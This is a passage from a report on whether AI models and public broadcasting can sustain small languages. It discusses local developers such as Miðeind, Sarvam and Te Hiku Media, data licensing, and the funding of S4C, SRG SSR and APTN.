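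AI judges would also have to become more reliable in small languages. In the joint test by government institutes, they often disagreed with human reviewers even in Telugu and Japanese, which have far more speakers and text than Maltese. Newer judges are probably better, but a company needs native speakers to find out whether they are good enough in Maltese.

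## Can small developers and communities earn a living from their own models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so speakers of a neglected language don't have to wait for a large AI company. Votee, a company in Hong Kong, does this for Cantonese with models from Meta and Alibaba. Gordon (2026), in *Hong Kong’s Votee AI is taking on English and Mandarin’s AI dominance*, reports that Votee trains models of about 70 billion parameters on 500 million to 1 billion tokens. Its chief executive, Pak-Sun Ting, puts the cost at roughly $250,000. Under the earlier assumptions about processor prices, one pass over a billion tokens costs about $900 in computing. Even fifty such passes would cost less than a fifth of that $250,000, so most of the money probably goes to staff and data.

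Some developers start with much smaller models. Lelapa AI's InkubaLM, which covers African languages including isiZulu, Yoruba and Swahili, has only 400 million parameters (Tanner and Kerry, 2025, *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?*). Those languages have many millions of speakers. Even much smaller groups can now afford to build a first model, but somebody then has to pay the team every year.

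### Why local developers sell to organisations

By the earlier estimate, an adapted model needs three to five employees, who cost $300,000 to $500,000 a year. If each subscriber brings in €24 a year, the developer needs between 12,500 and 21,000 subscribers (again treating a dollar as a euro). In a language with 400,000 speakers, that is 3 to 5% of all speakers, many of whom already use ChatGPT. Ten organisations paying $30,000 to $50,000 each would bring in the same amount.

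Organisations also need things that an ordinary chatbot subscription does not provide. A broadcaster may want to turn decades of recordings into searchable text. A ministry may want a translation program trained on its own past translations, and a bank may insist on a system that runs on its own computers to keep customers' details there. India's national identity agency, UIDAI, is buying such a system from the Indian developer Sarvam. According to PIB, the Indian government's press office, the system will run on UIDAI's premises and handle enrolment feedback and fraud alerts in ten languages.

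### Large languages with little competition for investors' money

Neither Votee nor Sarvam serves a small population. More than 80 million people speak Cantonese, about as many as speak Korean. Sarvam's home market has 1.4 billion people and 22 official languages, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA.

Votee sells to banks, and also to universities and government departments, which largely spend public money. Ting also offers these customers independence from foreign suppliers, who could "turn it off". Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan told Firstpost that the company works mainly with businesses, but also with governments.

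But much of the money behind Sarvam comes from investors. CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026) reports that $150 million of the $234 million came from HCLTech, an Indian IT services company that will also develop models with Sarvam for HCLTech's clients around the world. HCLTech may therefore bring Sarvam customers as well as capital. Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026) reports that Sarvam raised $346 million of the $399 million that went to Indian-language AI start-ups in 2026, which left $53 million for all the others.

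Investors expect future sales, but Business Today (2026) reported in March that Sarvam avoided using revenue and valuation to measure its progress and concentrated on technical capability. By November it had hired a former head of Google Cloud in India as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) describes turning the company's research into a sustainable business as the bigger test. Global companies already compete in India, and Dhruvaraj (2026) explains in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* that Sarvam's strategy is to make localisation and deployment part of what it sells.

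Krutrim, another Indian start-up, set out to build its own language models and chips, but now concentrates on renting out computing power and AI tools to companies. Entrepreneur India's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports INR 300 Cr Revenue in FY26* puts its revenue at about 3 billion rupees, or a little over $30 million, nearly three times the previous year's. Krutrim says it also became profitable. It apparently found renting out computing power a better business than building language models, even in a country with hundreds of millions of potential users.

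### Making a living from Icelandic

Miðeind, the company that helped OpenAI with Icelandic, is a better test for small populations, because fewer than 400,000 people live in Iceland. Its main product is Málstaður, a website that proofreads, translates, writes meeting minutes and searches dozens of dictionaries. In March 2025, Miðeind's news page, *Fréttir og greinar*, announced the site's 10,000th user. Miðeind's *Tveggja ára og talar betri íslensku en flest* (2026), a sponsored article from September, reports that over 40,000 Icelanders have used it.

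That is more than a tenth of the country, but not every user would pay. If a subscription brought in €100 a year, a team of three to five would need 3,000 to 5,000 subscribers paying every year, or 7.5% to 12.5% of everyone who had ever used the site. This is possible for a tool that people use at work, but the income would leave little for research.

Grants have paid for some of that research. Miðeind announced a growth grant from an Icelandic technology fund in 2023, money for two more projects in 2024, and a language technology grant in 2025. It also joined a three-year, €7 million European project to build a model for Germanic languages. Miðeind and the University of Iceland shared roughly a fifth of the budget. If they split their share equally, Miðeind received about €230,000 a year, enough for two or three employees. The project began in November 2023, so its three years are now over.

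A grant often covers only part of a project's cost, and the company must fund the rest. Miðeind (2025) told Iceland's culture ministry that it had a grant to develop automatic dubbing of television into Icelandic, in voices close to the actors' own, but had to contribute some of its own money. That money would have to come from sales, and the market for dubbing is small.

In the same letter, Miðeind asked the government to create more customers. A draft law would tax streaming companies up to 5% of their subscription income but let them pay less if they invested in Icelandic productions. Miðeind proposed that subtitling and dubbing foreign programmes should count as well. Icelandic broadcasters already have to subtitle or dub, but foreign streaming companies are exempt. The proposal would give those companies a reason to buy translation, which the market alone does not. Their payments would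 be private revenue but would depend on a tax rule.

### Grants that require developers to share their work

Grants can also weaken a developer's position against its competitors. LINGUA Africa, a programme for African languages, offers up to $50,000 in cash for collecting data, $100,000 for building a model, and $250,000 for trying out a product in a field such as health or farming. Start-ups can apply, but every project must contribute openly licensed resources (Vota, 2026, *Apply Now*).

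This condition helps the language, because other developers can build on the work and the data survives if the company closes. But the company cannot sell exclusive access to the data, and the maker of a general model can train on it for free. The cash for building a model also covers only one employee for a year, at $100,000 per employee. The programme adds credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, which help with training but don't pay wages.

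A plan from the Government of Iceland proposed similar support of 60 million krónur a year to put existing language technology to practical use. That is about €400,000, enough to pay roughly four employees for the whole country.

For the smallest languages, hardly anyone is left to buy a product. First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR), a project at Simon Fraser University in Canada, develops AI lessons and speech tools with four Indigenous communities. Its co-founder Caroline Running Wolf says some communities have only five speakers left, or none who learned the language as children (*FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages*, SFU News, 2026). Such models are meant to produce new speakers, and the university supplies the supercomputer.

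### Selling to a faith

Developers can also build a product for a religious group within a large language. Magisterium AI, for example, answers questions using a library of Catholic Church documents and cites the ones it uses. Its makers only have to supply the documents and a way to search them.

The Catholic Church has well over a billion members, many of whom speak a widely used language, and its dioceses, schools and publishers might also pay for such a tool. British Quakers have neither advantage. If 5% of the roughly 20,000 Quakers in Britain paid €24 a year, they would bring in €24,000, about a quarter of the cost of one employee. Quakers in other countries would help, as would a yearly payment from the Quakers' central organisation.

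General models also compete more strongly here than in Icelandic. *FaithfulBench* showed that a one-page guide can improve their advice considerably, so a small group may do better to write and maintain such a guide than to support a company. A paid product has to offer something a guide cannot, such as reliable quotations from thousands of documents.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station that belongs to five iwi (tribes), built its own speech recognition without relying on sales. Just over 200,000 people said in New Zealand's 2023 census that they could speak Māori. Harley (2025) recounts in *Teaching the machines to speak* that the station opened in 1990 in the far north of the country, after activism and court cases had forced the government to recognise Māori language rights in broadcasting.

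In 2013, elders met at Mahimaru Marae, a traditional meeting place, and agreed to nurture the region's language and use new technology to help it survive. The station put its archive online, and by 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so the station decided to build a program to do it.

To train that program, the station needed recordings with matching text, so it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud. MIT Technology Review reported that about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours in ten days. A commercial buyer would have struggled to match this. It would first have had to find 2,500 willing speakers, and 310 hours would then have cost between $31,000 and $46,500 at the best-case prices given earlier.

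The station then worked with Dragonfly Data Science, a local company, to build the first automatic transcription tool for Māori, and later an artificial Māori voice. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, says in RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) that its speech recognition is 92% accurate and better at Māori than the large technology companies' tools.

Tanner and Kerry report that Lionbridge, an American translation company, offered Te Hiku $45 an hour in connection with hundreds of hours of Māori audio. Te Hiku refused because it believed that Māori people should be the ones to profit from their language. It wrote its own licences, which require projects that use the data to benefit Māori. Refusing cost Te Hiku little, since 300 hours at $45 an hour comes to $13,500.

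The station has received far more from public funds. One government fund placed the engineer and physicist Keoni Mahelona there in 2015, and another began paying for the first speech recogniser in 2017. In 2019, according to Scoop, the station won about NZ$13 million for Papa Reo, a platform on which other small language communities can build their own tools. That is nearly NZ$1.9 million a year for seven years. MBIE, the ministry that funds Papa Reo, has also supported research on bilingual tools for climate change planning. The station's broadcasting has separate funding, including up to NZ$850,000 from Te Māngai Pāho, the Māori broadcasting funder, for regional news shared with a national news service.

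Papa Reo's seven-year grant, the largest of these, began in 2020 and so runs out around 2027. Selling the technology could replace some of that money. Scoop's *Language Accessibility Drives Speech Recognition Innovation From Isentia* reports that the media-monitoring company Isentia, whose customers include companies and government agencies, added Māori speech recognition to its service in 2023. So some organisations will pay for a service that includes Māori, at least when it is bundled with English.

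Te Hiku's agreements limit how far it can pursue such sales. In December 2023, the public broadcaster RNZ agreed to let Te Hiku train on its archive, the first time it had allowed this for AI tools. The national sound archive then consulted Māori about the terms. Te Hiku may use only material already broadcast and may not rebroadcast it, and nobody may make money from access to the recordings. Speakers have good reason to trust an organisation that accepts such terms, but an investor would probably want the right to sell the resulting tools.

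### Control or inclusion

A community that keeps its data to itself risks being left out of the models its members use most. Many Māori speakers also speak English, and if ChatGPT answers badly in Māori, they can easily switch to English. Tanner and Kerry report that IBM and the University of São Paulo paused work on a writing assistant for Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language of Brazil, when it raised concerns about exposing the language and culture online. The pause respected those concerns, but speakers go without the tool in the meantime.

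If a community hands over its data, though, it may get little in return and usually cannot take the data back. A company that has trained a model on recordings can't easily remove what the model learned from them. The company may also charge the same speakers for the product or drop their language in the next version.

A licence that charges outsiders is a possible compromise. The Esethu Framework, a licence for African language data, lets researchers and African-owned businesses use a dataset for free but requires other companies to pay. The fees are meant to create lasting jobs for the people who collect the data.

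It is doubtful that a company would pay much for data in a small language. In the example with 400,000 speakers, the company has only €13,000 a year left after training on the available text, so it would lose money if it paid more than that for new data. It might still pay more for the sake of its reputation or research. A fee makes more sense for Hausa or Yoruba, which have enough speakers to make access worth buying.

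Communities can also set different terms for different material. News articles and public notices are already on the web, where developers can probably find them, so withholding them achieves little. Old recordings of native speakers are much rarer and may contain family histories or ceremonies. A community could reasonably offer the articles and notices to every developer and keep the recordings under a licence like Te Hiku's.

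### When the general model catches up

The greatest commercial danger for a local developer is that a general model becomes good enough for its customers. Suppose a company has ten clients who each pay €40,000 a year, and its team costs €400,000 a year. If three clients switch to a general model, the company loses €120,000 in annual revenue but still needs almost the same team to serve the other seven.

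A local developer can even speed up a competitor's progress in its language. Miðeind, which sells Icelandic language tools, recruited the volunteers who trained GPT-4 in Icelandic. But refusing might not have protected it for long. In OpenAI's example, GPT-3 called Donald Duck "Donaldi Kjáni" (Donaldi the Fool) in Icelandic, while GPT-4 gave his correct Icelandic name, Andrés Önd, before the volunteers started. Iceland had also released much of its language data for anyone to use, so Miðeind could not have stopped other developers from using it.

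Miðeind's later record suggests that a local company can survive such competition for at least a few years. It launched Málstaður in September 2024, well after GPT-4 had improved, and still attracted tens of thousands of users. It also bought the dictionary service Snara in 2025. In *Feneyjar or Venezia?*, Miðeind acknowledges that Google and Microsoft translate Icelandic reasonably well, but says it has an advantage in specialised fields, where it can train its translator on a customer's texts. Yet in September 2025 it published an interview with its founder under a headline about looking for the right form for its purpose, so it may not see an ordinary company as its final form.

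Votee also sells local knowledge that general models still lack. In tests that Votee sponsored, general models handled everyday Cantonese fairly well but often failed on local questions. The earlier results on regional exam questions suggest that the same gap exists in other languages, though it may narrow as models improve.

Private installation gives local developers some protection from ChatGPT, but not from better open-weight models. DeepSeek-V4 played the dialogue games almost as well in Maltese as in English without any local adaptation. A Maltese bank with capable engineers could install it directly, and a local developer would then have to earn its fee by working with the bank's own documents, integrating the model with the bank's other software, and helping when something goes wrong. The same model did much worse in Irish, so a developer could still charge for better Irish.

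These companies are a biased sample because they have all survived long enough for investors, governments or journalists to notice them. Start-ups that never find a second customer usually close without announcing it, so the failure rate among small developers is probably higher than these cases suggest. When a developer closes, another team can train a newer open-weight model on the developer's recordings and texts if the community has its own copies and the right to use them.

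## What have public broadcasters done for minority languages?

Like AI, television in a small language has high fixed costs and few customers. Several governments have responded by giving a broadcaster public money and a public service mandate, a legal duty to provide a service that would not pay for itself. Some of these broadcasters have run for more than forty years, so there is a long record of what publicly funded television can do for a small language.

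### How a public service mandate works

A mandate usually combines a legal duty, a protected source of money, an independent board and a regulator. UK law requires S4C, the Welsh-language television channel, to offer a wide range of programmes in Welsh. Its money comes from the television licence fee, which households that watch live television must pay whether or not they know any Welsh. A board runs the channel, so ministers don't choose the programmes. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, checks that S4C does what the law requires. S4C's annual report for 2024–25 also includes a certificate from the state auditor, on which Parliament relies (S4C, 2025).

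This arrangement removes the incentive that led Steiner's rival channels to show the majority's programme. A channel with a mandate receives its money for serving the minority and would break the law if it left them for a larger audience. But the protection is partial, because UK ministers appoint S4C's chair and Parliament can change the duty and the funding.

The table compares S4C with four other public broadcasters. Speaker numbers come from recent censuses and official surveys. S4C's budget is its public funding for 2020–21, as given in Nation.Cymru's *Welsh language channel S4C worth twice as much to the economy*. The other budgets are approximate and from different years, so they show only the rough scale of spending.

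| Broadcaster | Founded | Speakers | Public money per year | Who pays | Cost per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4C (Welsh) | 1982 | 538,000 | £96 million | UK licence-fee payers and, in 2020–21, the UK government | £179 |
| TG4 (Irish) | 1996 | 1.87 million | About €60 million | Irish government | About €32 |
| BBC ALBA (Scottish Gaelic) | 2008 | 70,000 | About £23 million | Scottish Government and UK licence-fee payers | About £330 |
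| Whakaata Māori | 2004 | 214,000 | NZ$35–50 million | New Zealand government | NZ$160–230 |
| RTR (Romansh) | 1946 | 40,000 | About CHF 25 million | Swiss fee payers | About CHF 625 |

BBC ALBA has about a quarter of S4C's money but costs nearly twice as much per speaker, as expected when most costs are fixed. RTR costs even more per speaker, although it only runs a radio station and makes a small amount of television for other channels. TG4's cost per speaker looks low only because so many Irish people learned the language at school. About 72,000 people speak Irish every day outside education, and TG4 costs over €800 for each of them.

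The size of a minority-language channel's audience depends partly on whether majority-language speakers can understand it. In 2021–22, public channels in minority languages that these speakers can easily understand had 10 to 15% of viewing, compared with 1 to 3% for channels in languages they find hard to understand. Spanish speakers can follow much of a programme in Catalan, but English speakers need subtitles to follow one in Welsh.

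### How Wales got its channel

Commercial broadcasters took an early interest in Welsh. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, the BBC had assumed that its commercial rival ITV would ignore the language. Then Granada, an ITV company based in Manchester, launched two one-hour Welsh programmes a week, when the BBC was offering half an hour. Both broadcasters knew that such programmes drew few viewers.

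For the next two decades, Welsh programmes shared channels with English ones. Every hour in Welsh displaced an hour in English, which annoyed many viewers who did not speak Welsh. Welsh speakers, meanwhile, got only a few hours a week. Campaigners therefore wanted a separate channel. Members of the Welsh Language Society refused to pay the licence fee and damaged transmitters, and some went to prison.

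In 1979 the Conservatives promised to put Welsh programmes on Britain's planned fourth channel, but they dropped the promise after winning the election. In May 1980 Gwynfor Evans, the president of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, announced that he would fast to death unless the government kept the promise. The government gave way that September, and S4C went on air in November 1982.

The government was therefore paying for political peace as well as television. Times Higher Education's *The power of Superted*, written in the 1990s, credits S4C with "taking the heat out of the language debate". The whole of Wales benefited from this, but no advertiser or subscriber would have paid for it.

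### Four ways of paying for S4C

S4C has had a duty to broadcast in Welsh since 1982, but its funding has changed several times. At first the ITV companies paid for it and, in return, sold the advertising on the channel. From 1993 the UK government paid a grant, which was tied by law first to television advertising revenue and later to inflation. The grant was about £70 million a year when Times Higher Education reported on it.

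In October 2010 the government announced that it would cut S4C's funding by about a quarter in real terms over four years and move most of the cost to the licence fee. Parliament then repealed the legal formula that had protected S4C's funding by linking it to inflation, which took only one new act.

Since 2022 the licence fee has supplied nearly all of S4C's public money, and this will continue until at least March 2028. The BBC's *S4C's linear viewing figures down as digital grows* reports that the channel also gets about £7.5 million a year from the government, and that its weekly television audience fell slightly from 310,000 in 2023–24 to 306,000 in 2024–25.

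Licence fee funding is now at risk. The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, says in Advanced Television's *BBC* (2026) that 94% of adults use the BBC each month but fewer than 80% of households pay the fee. The BBC is looking for £500 million in savings and says it cannot sustain its public service mission without a new funding model. S4C's funding will depend on whether that model includes it, and S4C has far too few viewers to decide the outcome.

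### How Switzerland pays for four languages

Switzerland has one public broadcaster, SRG SSR, for all its national languages. The law requires it to offer services of equal value in German, French and Italian, and to serve Romansh speakers. Every household pays the same fee, currently CHF 335 a year, and larger businesses pay a levy based on their turnover.

SRG divides its income among the language regions according to what their programmes cost rather than what each region pays in. The German-speaking region supplies a little over 70% of the money and receives about 43% for its own programmes. French-speaking Switzerland supplies just under a quarter and receives about a third. The Italian-speaking region supplies about 4% and receives about 22%, while Romansh programmes receive about 2%.

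If SRG has CHF 1.25 billion of fee income to distribute, the Italian-speaking region pays in about CHF 50 million and receives about CHF 275 million. Without money from the other regions, its households would have to pay over CHF 1,800 a year, about five and a half times the present fee, to maintain that funding. If they didn't, Italian speakers in Ticino would have to accept a much smaller service or watch television from Italy, which has little reason to cover Swiss politics.

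On 8 March 2026 the Swiss voted on "200 francs is enough!", an initiative to cut the household broadcasting fee to CHF 200 and end the levy on businesses. SwissCommunity's *Vote of confidence for public broadcaster* reports that SRG, the national broadcaster, would have lost nearly half its budget. *Swiss voters reject plan to cut broadcasting fee and back individual taxation* (Le News, 2026) reports that 61.95% voted no and that every canton rejected the initiative, including the German-speaking ones that pay for the others.

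SRG SSR's *The rejection of the initiative '200 francs is enough!'* (2026) interprets the result as a commitment to programmes in all language regions. That reads a little too much into the vote, which was not about the transfer between regions. German speakers who voted no were also protecting German programmes. But the transfer is probably so secure because the same fee funds both. Voters who want to stop paying for Romansh can't cut the fee without also cutting their own news and sport. By contrast, S4C has its own budget, which the government could cut in 2010 without most viewers in England noticing.

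Support for the fee is also less solid than two victories suggest. In 2018, 71.6% voted against abolishing it altogether, according to Zeller's *Popular initiative to halve SRG funding clearly rejected* (2026). The 2026 proposal was milder, so the lower no vote does not prove that opinion has shifted, but nearly four in ten voters supported a very deep cut. The fee is falling anyway, as the government has already moved to reduce it to CHF 300 by 2029, according to the German broadcaster DW.

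### What the money achieved

Public funding can have three different results: the service survives, people use it, and people speak the language more. Survival is the easiest to show. All five broadcasters in the table still exist, and a purely commercial channel would have had great difficulty lasting as long as any of them.

How much people use these broadcasts is less certain but still measurable. S4C's weekly television audience equals about 57% of the number of Welsh speakers in Wales, though it includes non-Welsh speakers who watch the sport or read the subtitles. Audiences can also grow when a broadcaster serves them well. *Support for Minority Languages in Europe* (Grin, Moring and colleagues, 2002) reports that Finland's Swedish-language public radio service and Ireland's Irish-language Raidió na Gaeltachta had both gained listeners.

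Broadcasting's effect on speaking is the hardest to establish. Grin, Moring and colleagues argue that people need the capacity, opportunity and desire to use a language. A television channel mainly gives them an opportunity to hear it. The channel may help children learn words or make teenagers think better of the language, but people can watch regularly without ever speaking it.

### What an hour of Welsh costs

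*The cost-effectiveness evaluation of minority language policies*, by the economists Grin and Vaillancourt (1999), is the best-known attempt to compare such policies. It covers bilingual road signs and Welsh-medium television in Wales, Basque-medium schooling, and a scheme to encourage private businesses in Ireland to put up signs in Irish. *Evaluating Language Policy and Planning* (Gazzola, Grin and Vaillancourt, 2015) explains how the comparison worked.

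These policies produce very different things, so Grin and Vaillancourt measured each by the hours people spend using the language because of it. They also had to spread the cost of lasting objects over time. Suppose a €1,000 road sign lasts 20 years, and the money could have earned 5% a year elsewhere. The sign then costs €50 in wear and €50 in lost return, or €100 in total, each year.

They then scored each policy from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) on four kinds of effect and on cost. The table gives the results, with costs for 1997 in euros.

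| Policy | Cost per hour of use | Speakers' skill | Number of speakers | Attitudes | Language use | Cost score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque-medium schooling | €0.10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Welsh-medium television | €0.50 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Irish signs on private businesses | €0.02 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 30 |
| Welsh road signs | €1.98 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 42 |

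Television costs five times as much per hour as schooling but ranks second overall. Adding up the four effects without considering cost gives the same order. Ranking by cost alone would change it, since the Irish signs were by far the cheapest policy.

The costs are partly calculated from spending data, but the scores for effects are the economists' own judgements, based on published work and conversations with informed people. Nobody measured how far S4C improved attitudes to Welsh. Adding the scores also treats each effect as equally important. A government that mainly wanted more speakers would look at the column for that effect, where television scores 7 and schooling 2. So even these economists, whose study is favourable to Welsh television, do not credit it with creating many new speakers.

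Schooling in Basque has a low cost because only the incremental cost counts, as in Faulhaber's test, and the children would have gone to school anyway. By contrast, most of S4C's budget is an extra cost because the state would not otherwise have paid for a Welsh television channel.

Radio is much cheaper than television. Grin, Moring and colleagues put the cost of an hour's listening at 10 to 15 cents for Swedish radio in Finland and about 20 cents for Raidió na Gaeltachta. They also found that extending existing Basque television to France cost less than 2.5 cents per viewer per day, because it needed only masts and transmitters. A language spoken on both sides of a border can therefore gain a lot when broadcasters cooperate.

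*Language Revitalisation Policy* (Grin and Vaillancourt, 1998), a paper for the New Zealand Treasury, applied the same approach to Māori six years before the Māori channel opened.

### Does television make people speak a language?

People who speak a language well are more likely to watch television in it, so a survey finding that viewers of S4C, the Welsh-language channel, speak more Welsh than other people would not show that the channel caused the difference. Vincze and Harwood (2015) examine this direction of influence among young people in language minorities, including German speakers in northern Italy. They look at how identity and language skills together affect which television these young people prefer and watch.

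A convincing test of whether a channel leads people to speak a minority language more would compare people who could receive the channel with similar people who could not, for reasons unrelated to their language. Economists have used this kind of comparison to estimate how the Catalan channel TV3, which reached different towns at different times in the 1980s, affected elections. The channel raised turnout, but this does not show whether people spoke more Catalan.

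Kao used a similar method for Spanish-language television in the United States. A federal rule protects a station's signal from interference within a certain distance of its antenna, so Kao could compare households just inside the limit with those just outside. However, Kao studied effects on education and Hispanic identity, and Spanish has tens of millions of U.S. speakers. Neither study shows whether a channel makes people speak a small language more.

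New Zealand's Māori channel tried to measure its effect on the language after funders questioned the value of programmes that people only watch or listen to. *Winner of the Social and Community category*, by the research firm Verian, describes how the firm combined several methods to separate the channel's influence from everything else that leads people to use Māori. Verian says no other Indigenous broadcaster had managed this. But Verian was working for the channel, and its description won an industry award for effectiveness, so this is not independent evidence.

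The causal evidence is stronger for schools. *Language-in-education, language skills and the intergenerational transmission of language* (Caminal, Cappellari and Di Paolo) examines a reform that introduced teaching in both Catalan and Spanish in Catalonia's schools. Native Spanish speakers who learned more Catalan because of the reform were more likely to speak it to their own children. Passing a language on to children matters most for its future, and the finding agrees with the high score Grin and Vaillancourt gave Basque schooling.

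Supporters of minority-language television often argue that it works by giving the language prestige. An expert witness made this argument in New Zealand's courts from the 1980s, when Māori litigants claimed that the Treaty of Waitangi obliged the state to protect their language through broadcasting. In *Advocating for a Threatened Language*, the witness writes that broadcasting helps give the Māori language the prestige that will make speakers want to use it.

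The argument is plausible but has not always held up. *The effect of prestige in language maintenance* reports that an earlier study by Casesnoves and Sankoff in Valencia, where Catalan had gained prestige, found that prestige had no significant effect on which language people chose. People can admire a language and still speak another with their friends, so better attitudes alone are not enough to count as success. Prestige may still have an effect elsewhere, particularly where speakers have been ashamed of their language.

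### Why a channel's survival says little about its language

One MP told the House of Commons that the number of Welsh speakers fell from 900,000 in 1901 to 500,000 in 1981 and had since stabilised "largely thanks to the work of S4C, and others" (Parallel Parliament). The MP's evidence for crediting S4C is mostly timing, since the Welsh-language channel opened in 1982.

The later numbers fit this explanation poorly. Censuses counted about 582,000 Welsh speakers in 2001, 562,000 in 2011 and 538,000 in 2021, although S4C was on air throughout. Schools also changed at about the same time as television, as Welsh-medium education expanded and, from around 1990, Welsh became a compulsory subject for nearly all pupils in Wales. Much of the earlier growth was among children, which points to schools more than to television.

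In Ireland, TG4 has broadcast in Irish since 1996, but the number of people who speak Irish every day outside education fell from about 77,000 in 2011 to 72,000 in 2022. In Scotland, where the Gaelic channel BBC ALBA had opened shortly before, the number who can speak Gaelic rose from about 58,000 to 70,000 over the same period. Yet in the Western Isles, where Gaelic is strongest, the share of people who speak it fell from about 52% to 45%.

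All three channels survived whether the number of speakers rose or fell, because they depend on law and public money. Their survival is good evidence of political support for the languages, but not of what people speak at home. The declines in Welsh and Irish don't show that television failed, since they might have been faster without it.

People who can speak a language don't always use it. The Welsh Language Commissioner's *The use of Welsh among children and young people* reports that even fluent speakers and those who learned Welsh at home use it too little outside school. In Grin and Moring's terms, these young people have the capacity to use Welsh but lack the opportunities or desire. S4C gives them something to watch in Welsh, but it probably doesn't give them a reason to message each other in Welsh.

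### Political dependence

A broadcaster that depends on public money can suffer from a decision it has no part in, and the 2010 cut is the clearest case. The Welsh Parliament cannot make up for the cut by changing the law, because only the UK Parliament can legislate on broadcasting. *Take 2* (2026), a Welsh Parliament committee report, notes that the committee had already judged the supply of media in Wales inadequate two years earlier, but that it was unclear who would improve it.

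However, bringing the decision closer to Welsh speakers might not make the funding more secure. When Wales was about to get its own assembly in the late 1990s, Times Higher Education warned that S4C's £70 million, a tiny item in the UK budget that few people questioned, would look different next to Welsh spending on health and schools.

Decisions about public funding are also easier to challenge than a company's. To end S4C, politicians would have to debate and pass a law, and Welsh speakers could vote them out, whereas a technology company can leave Welsh out of its next product without telling anyone.

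### Cost and who benefits

Based on its 2020–21 funding and 2024–25 audience, S4C costs about £315 a year, or £6 a week, for each weekly television viewer. Counting online viewers lowers the figure somewhat, but it is still far more than the audience would pay for a single channel.

S4C often defends itself by pointing to its economic contribution. Research it commissioned found that it contributed £150.3 million to the Welsh economy in 2024–25 and supported more than 2,500 jobs (S4C, 2025). This is a weak defence of a language policy, since spending the same money on Welsh hospitals would also create jobs. Gazzola and colleagues explain, in the case of Canada's translation industry, that an industry's size shows what resources a policy uses rather than what society gains from them.

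A better defence counts benefits to speakers, but these are hard to price. Gazzola and colleagues describe an estimate of the costs and benefits of Canada's official languages law, which requires the federal government to serve people in French as well as English. The law's extra costs in 2006, including part of the cost of public broadcasting in French, were about C$1.58 billion. It saved French speakers the time and translation fees they would otherwise have needed to deal with the government in English. These savings were estimated at C$640 million for people who knew only French, or C$1.17 billion if bilingual people whose first language was French were also counted.

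By that measure the law costs more than it is worth, but the measure leaves out nearly everything a broadcaster is for, such as a shared public life, entertainment and the value of a language to its other speakers. The result also depends heavily on whether bilingual people are counted. Nearly all Welsh speakers know English, so counting only those who strictly need Welsh would put the benefit of S4C close to zero. S4C is therefore worth its budget only if people's preference for their own language deserves public money.

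Critics also worry that such a channel ends up serving the people who make its programmes. A NZ Herald editorial on the planned Māori channel argued that the government could have invited broadcasters to compete for subsidies. By funding a single channel instead, it had to find other ways to check value and prevent extravagance. S4C reduces this risk by buying most of its programmes from independent companies, but few companies can produce television in Welsh, so competition is limited. The state auditor examines S4C's accounts and can establish that the money went where S4C said it did, but not whether the programmes were worth making. When a broadcaster measures its success in jobs, it is counting a benefit that goes first to its suppliers.

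### An audience that is leaving television

Young people watch less broadcast television everywhere, and a channel for a small language needs to keep them. S4C is moving its programmes online and has had some success in attracting younger viewers. Monthly viewing on YouTube, BBC iPlayer and S4C's own player grew by 22% in a year, according to Advanced Television's *S4C reports record streaming hours* (2026). More than half the viewers of its singing contest *Y Llais* were under 45, which was true of very few peak-time series on any main channel.

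Some of the other gains mean less. S4C's posts on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok appeared on people's screens 35.6 million times a month, up 83%, but someone who scrolls past a clip in two seconds gets far less Welsh than someone who watches for an hour. S4C also gives up some control when it moves to YouTube. It has its own television channel, but YouTube controls which videos its software recommends, and most of those are in English.

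Broadcasting mandates also protect only the languages that have them. Cornish has a few hundred fluent speakers and no channel of its own. The *Cornish Public Service Broadcaster Research Project Scoping Study Report* (2019) considered what a Cornish service might look like, using S4C and the Gaelic and Māori broadcasters among its examples. Wales had half a million Welsh speakers, a nationalist party and a leader who was prepared to go on hunger strike. Smaller groups seldom have that much influence over a government.

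## Have subsidies, quotas and carriage rules worked on private media?

Governments can also support a small language without owning a channel. They can require cable companies to carry a channel in the language, pay private newspapers to publish in it, require streaming services to offer programmes in it, or charge those services a levy and give the money to producers. Private companies own AI models too, so these policies resemble what a government could do about AI more closely than a broadcaster like S4C does.

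Such a policy has to give the people who do the work a stable income and leave them free to decide what to publish. It also has to help their work reach an audience, and it should be hard for a company to satisfy the rules without serving anyone.

### A fee on every television bill

The Aboriginal Peoples Television Network (APTN) began broadcasting across Canada in 1999. The broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), requires cable and satellite companies to include APTN in their basic package and pay it a fixed monthly fee for every subscriber, whether or not the subscriber watches it. The CRTC (2024) raised the fee from 35 to 38 Canadian cents, or C$4.56 a year. If about 9 million households subscribe, APTN receives about C$41 million a year.

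In return for the extra three cents, APTN promised to replace four similar feeds with two, one of them with 100 hours a week of programming in Indigenous languages. Canada has about 70 Indigenous languages, so an equal split would give each one less than an hour and a half a week.

Five distributors told the CRTC they liked the new channels but opposed the higher fee. APTN argued that inflation and the loss of subscribers were reducing its income. The CRTC found neither reason sufficient, but approved the increase because viewers would get more programmes in Indigenous languages. The fee therefore doesn't follow APTN's costs, and the channel has to justify each increase anew. But it makes its case to a regulator, which gives it more protection from ministers than S4C had in 2010.

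A distributor can obey the rule by carrying the channel without promoting it. APTN can fill part of its 100 hours with repeats, and it plans to draw on its library. Because the fee doesn't depend on ratings, APTN can afford to make programmes for very small audiences, but its income doesn't show whether people watch them.

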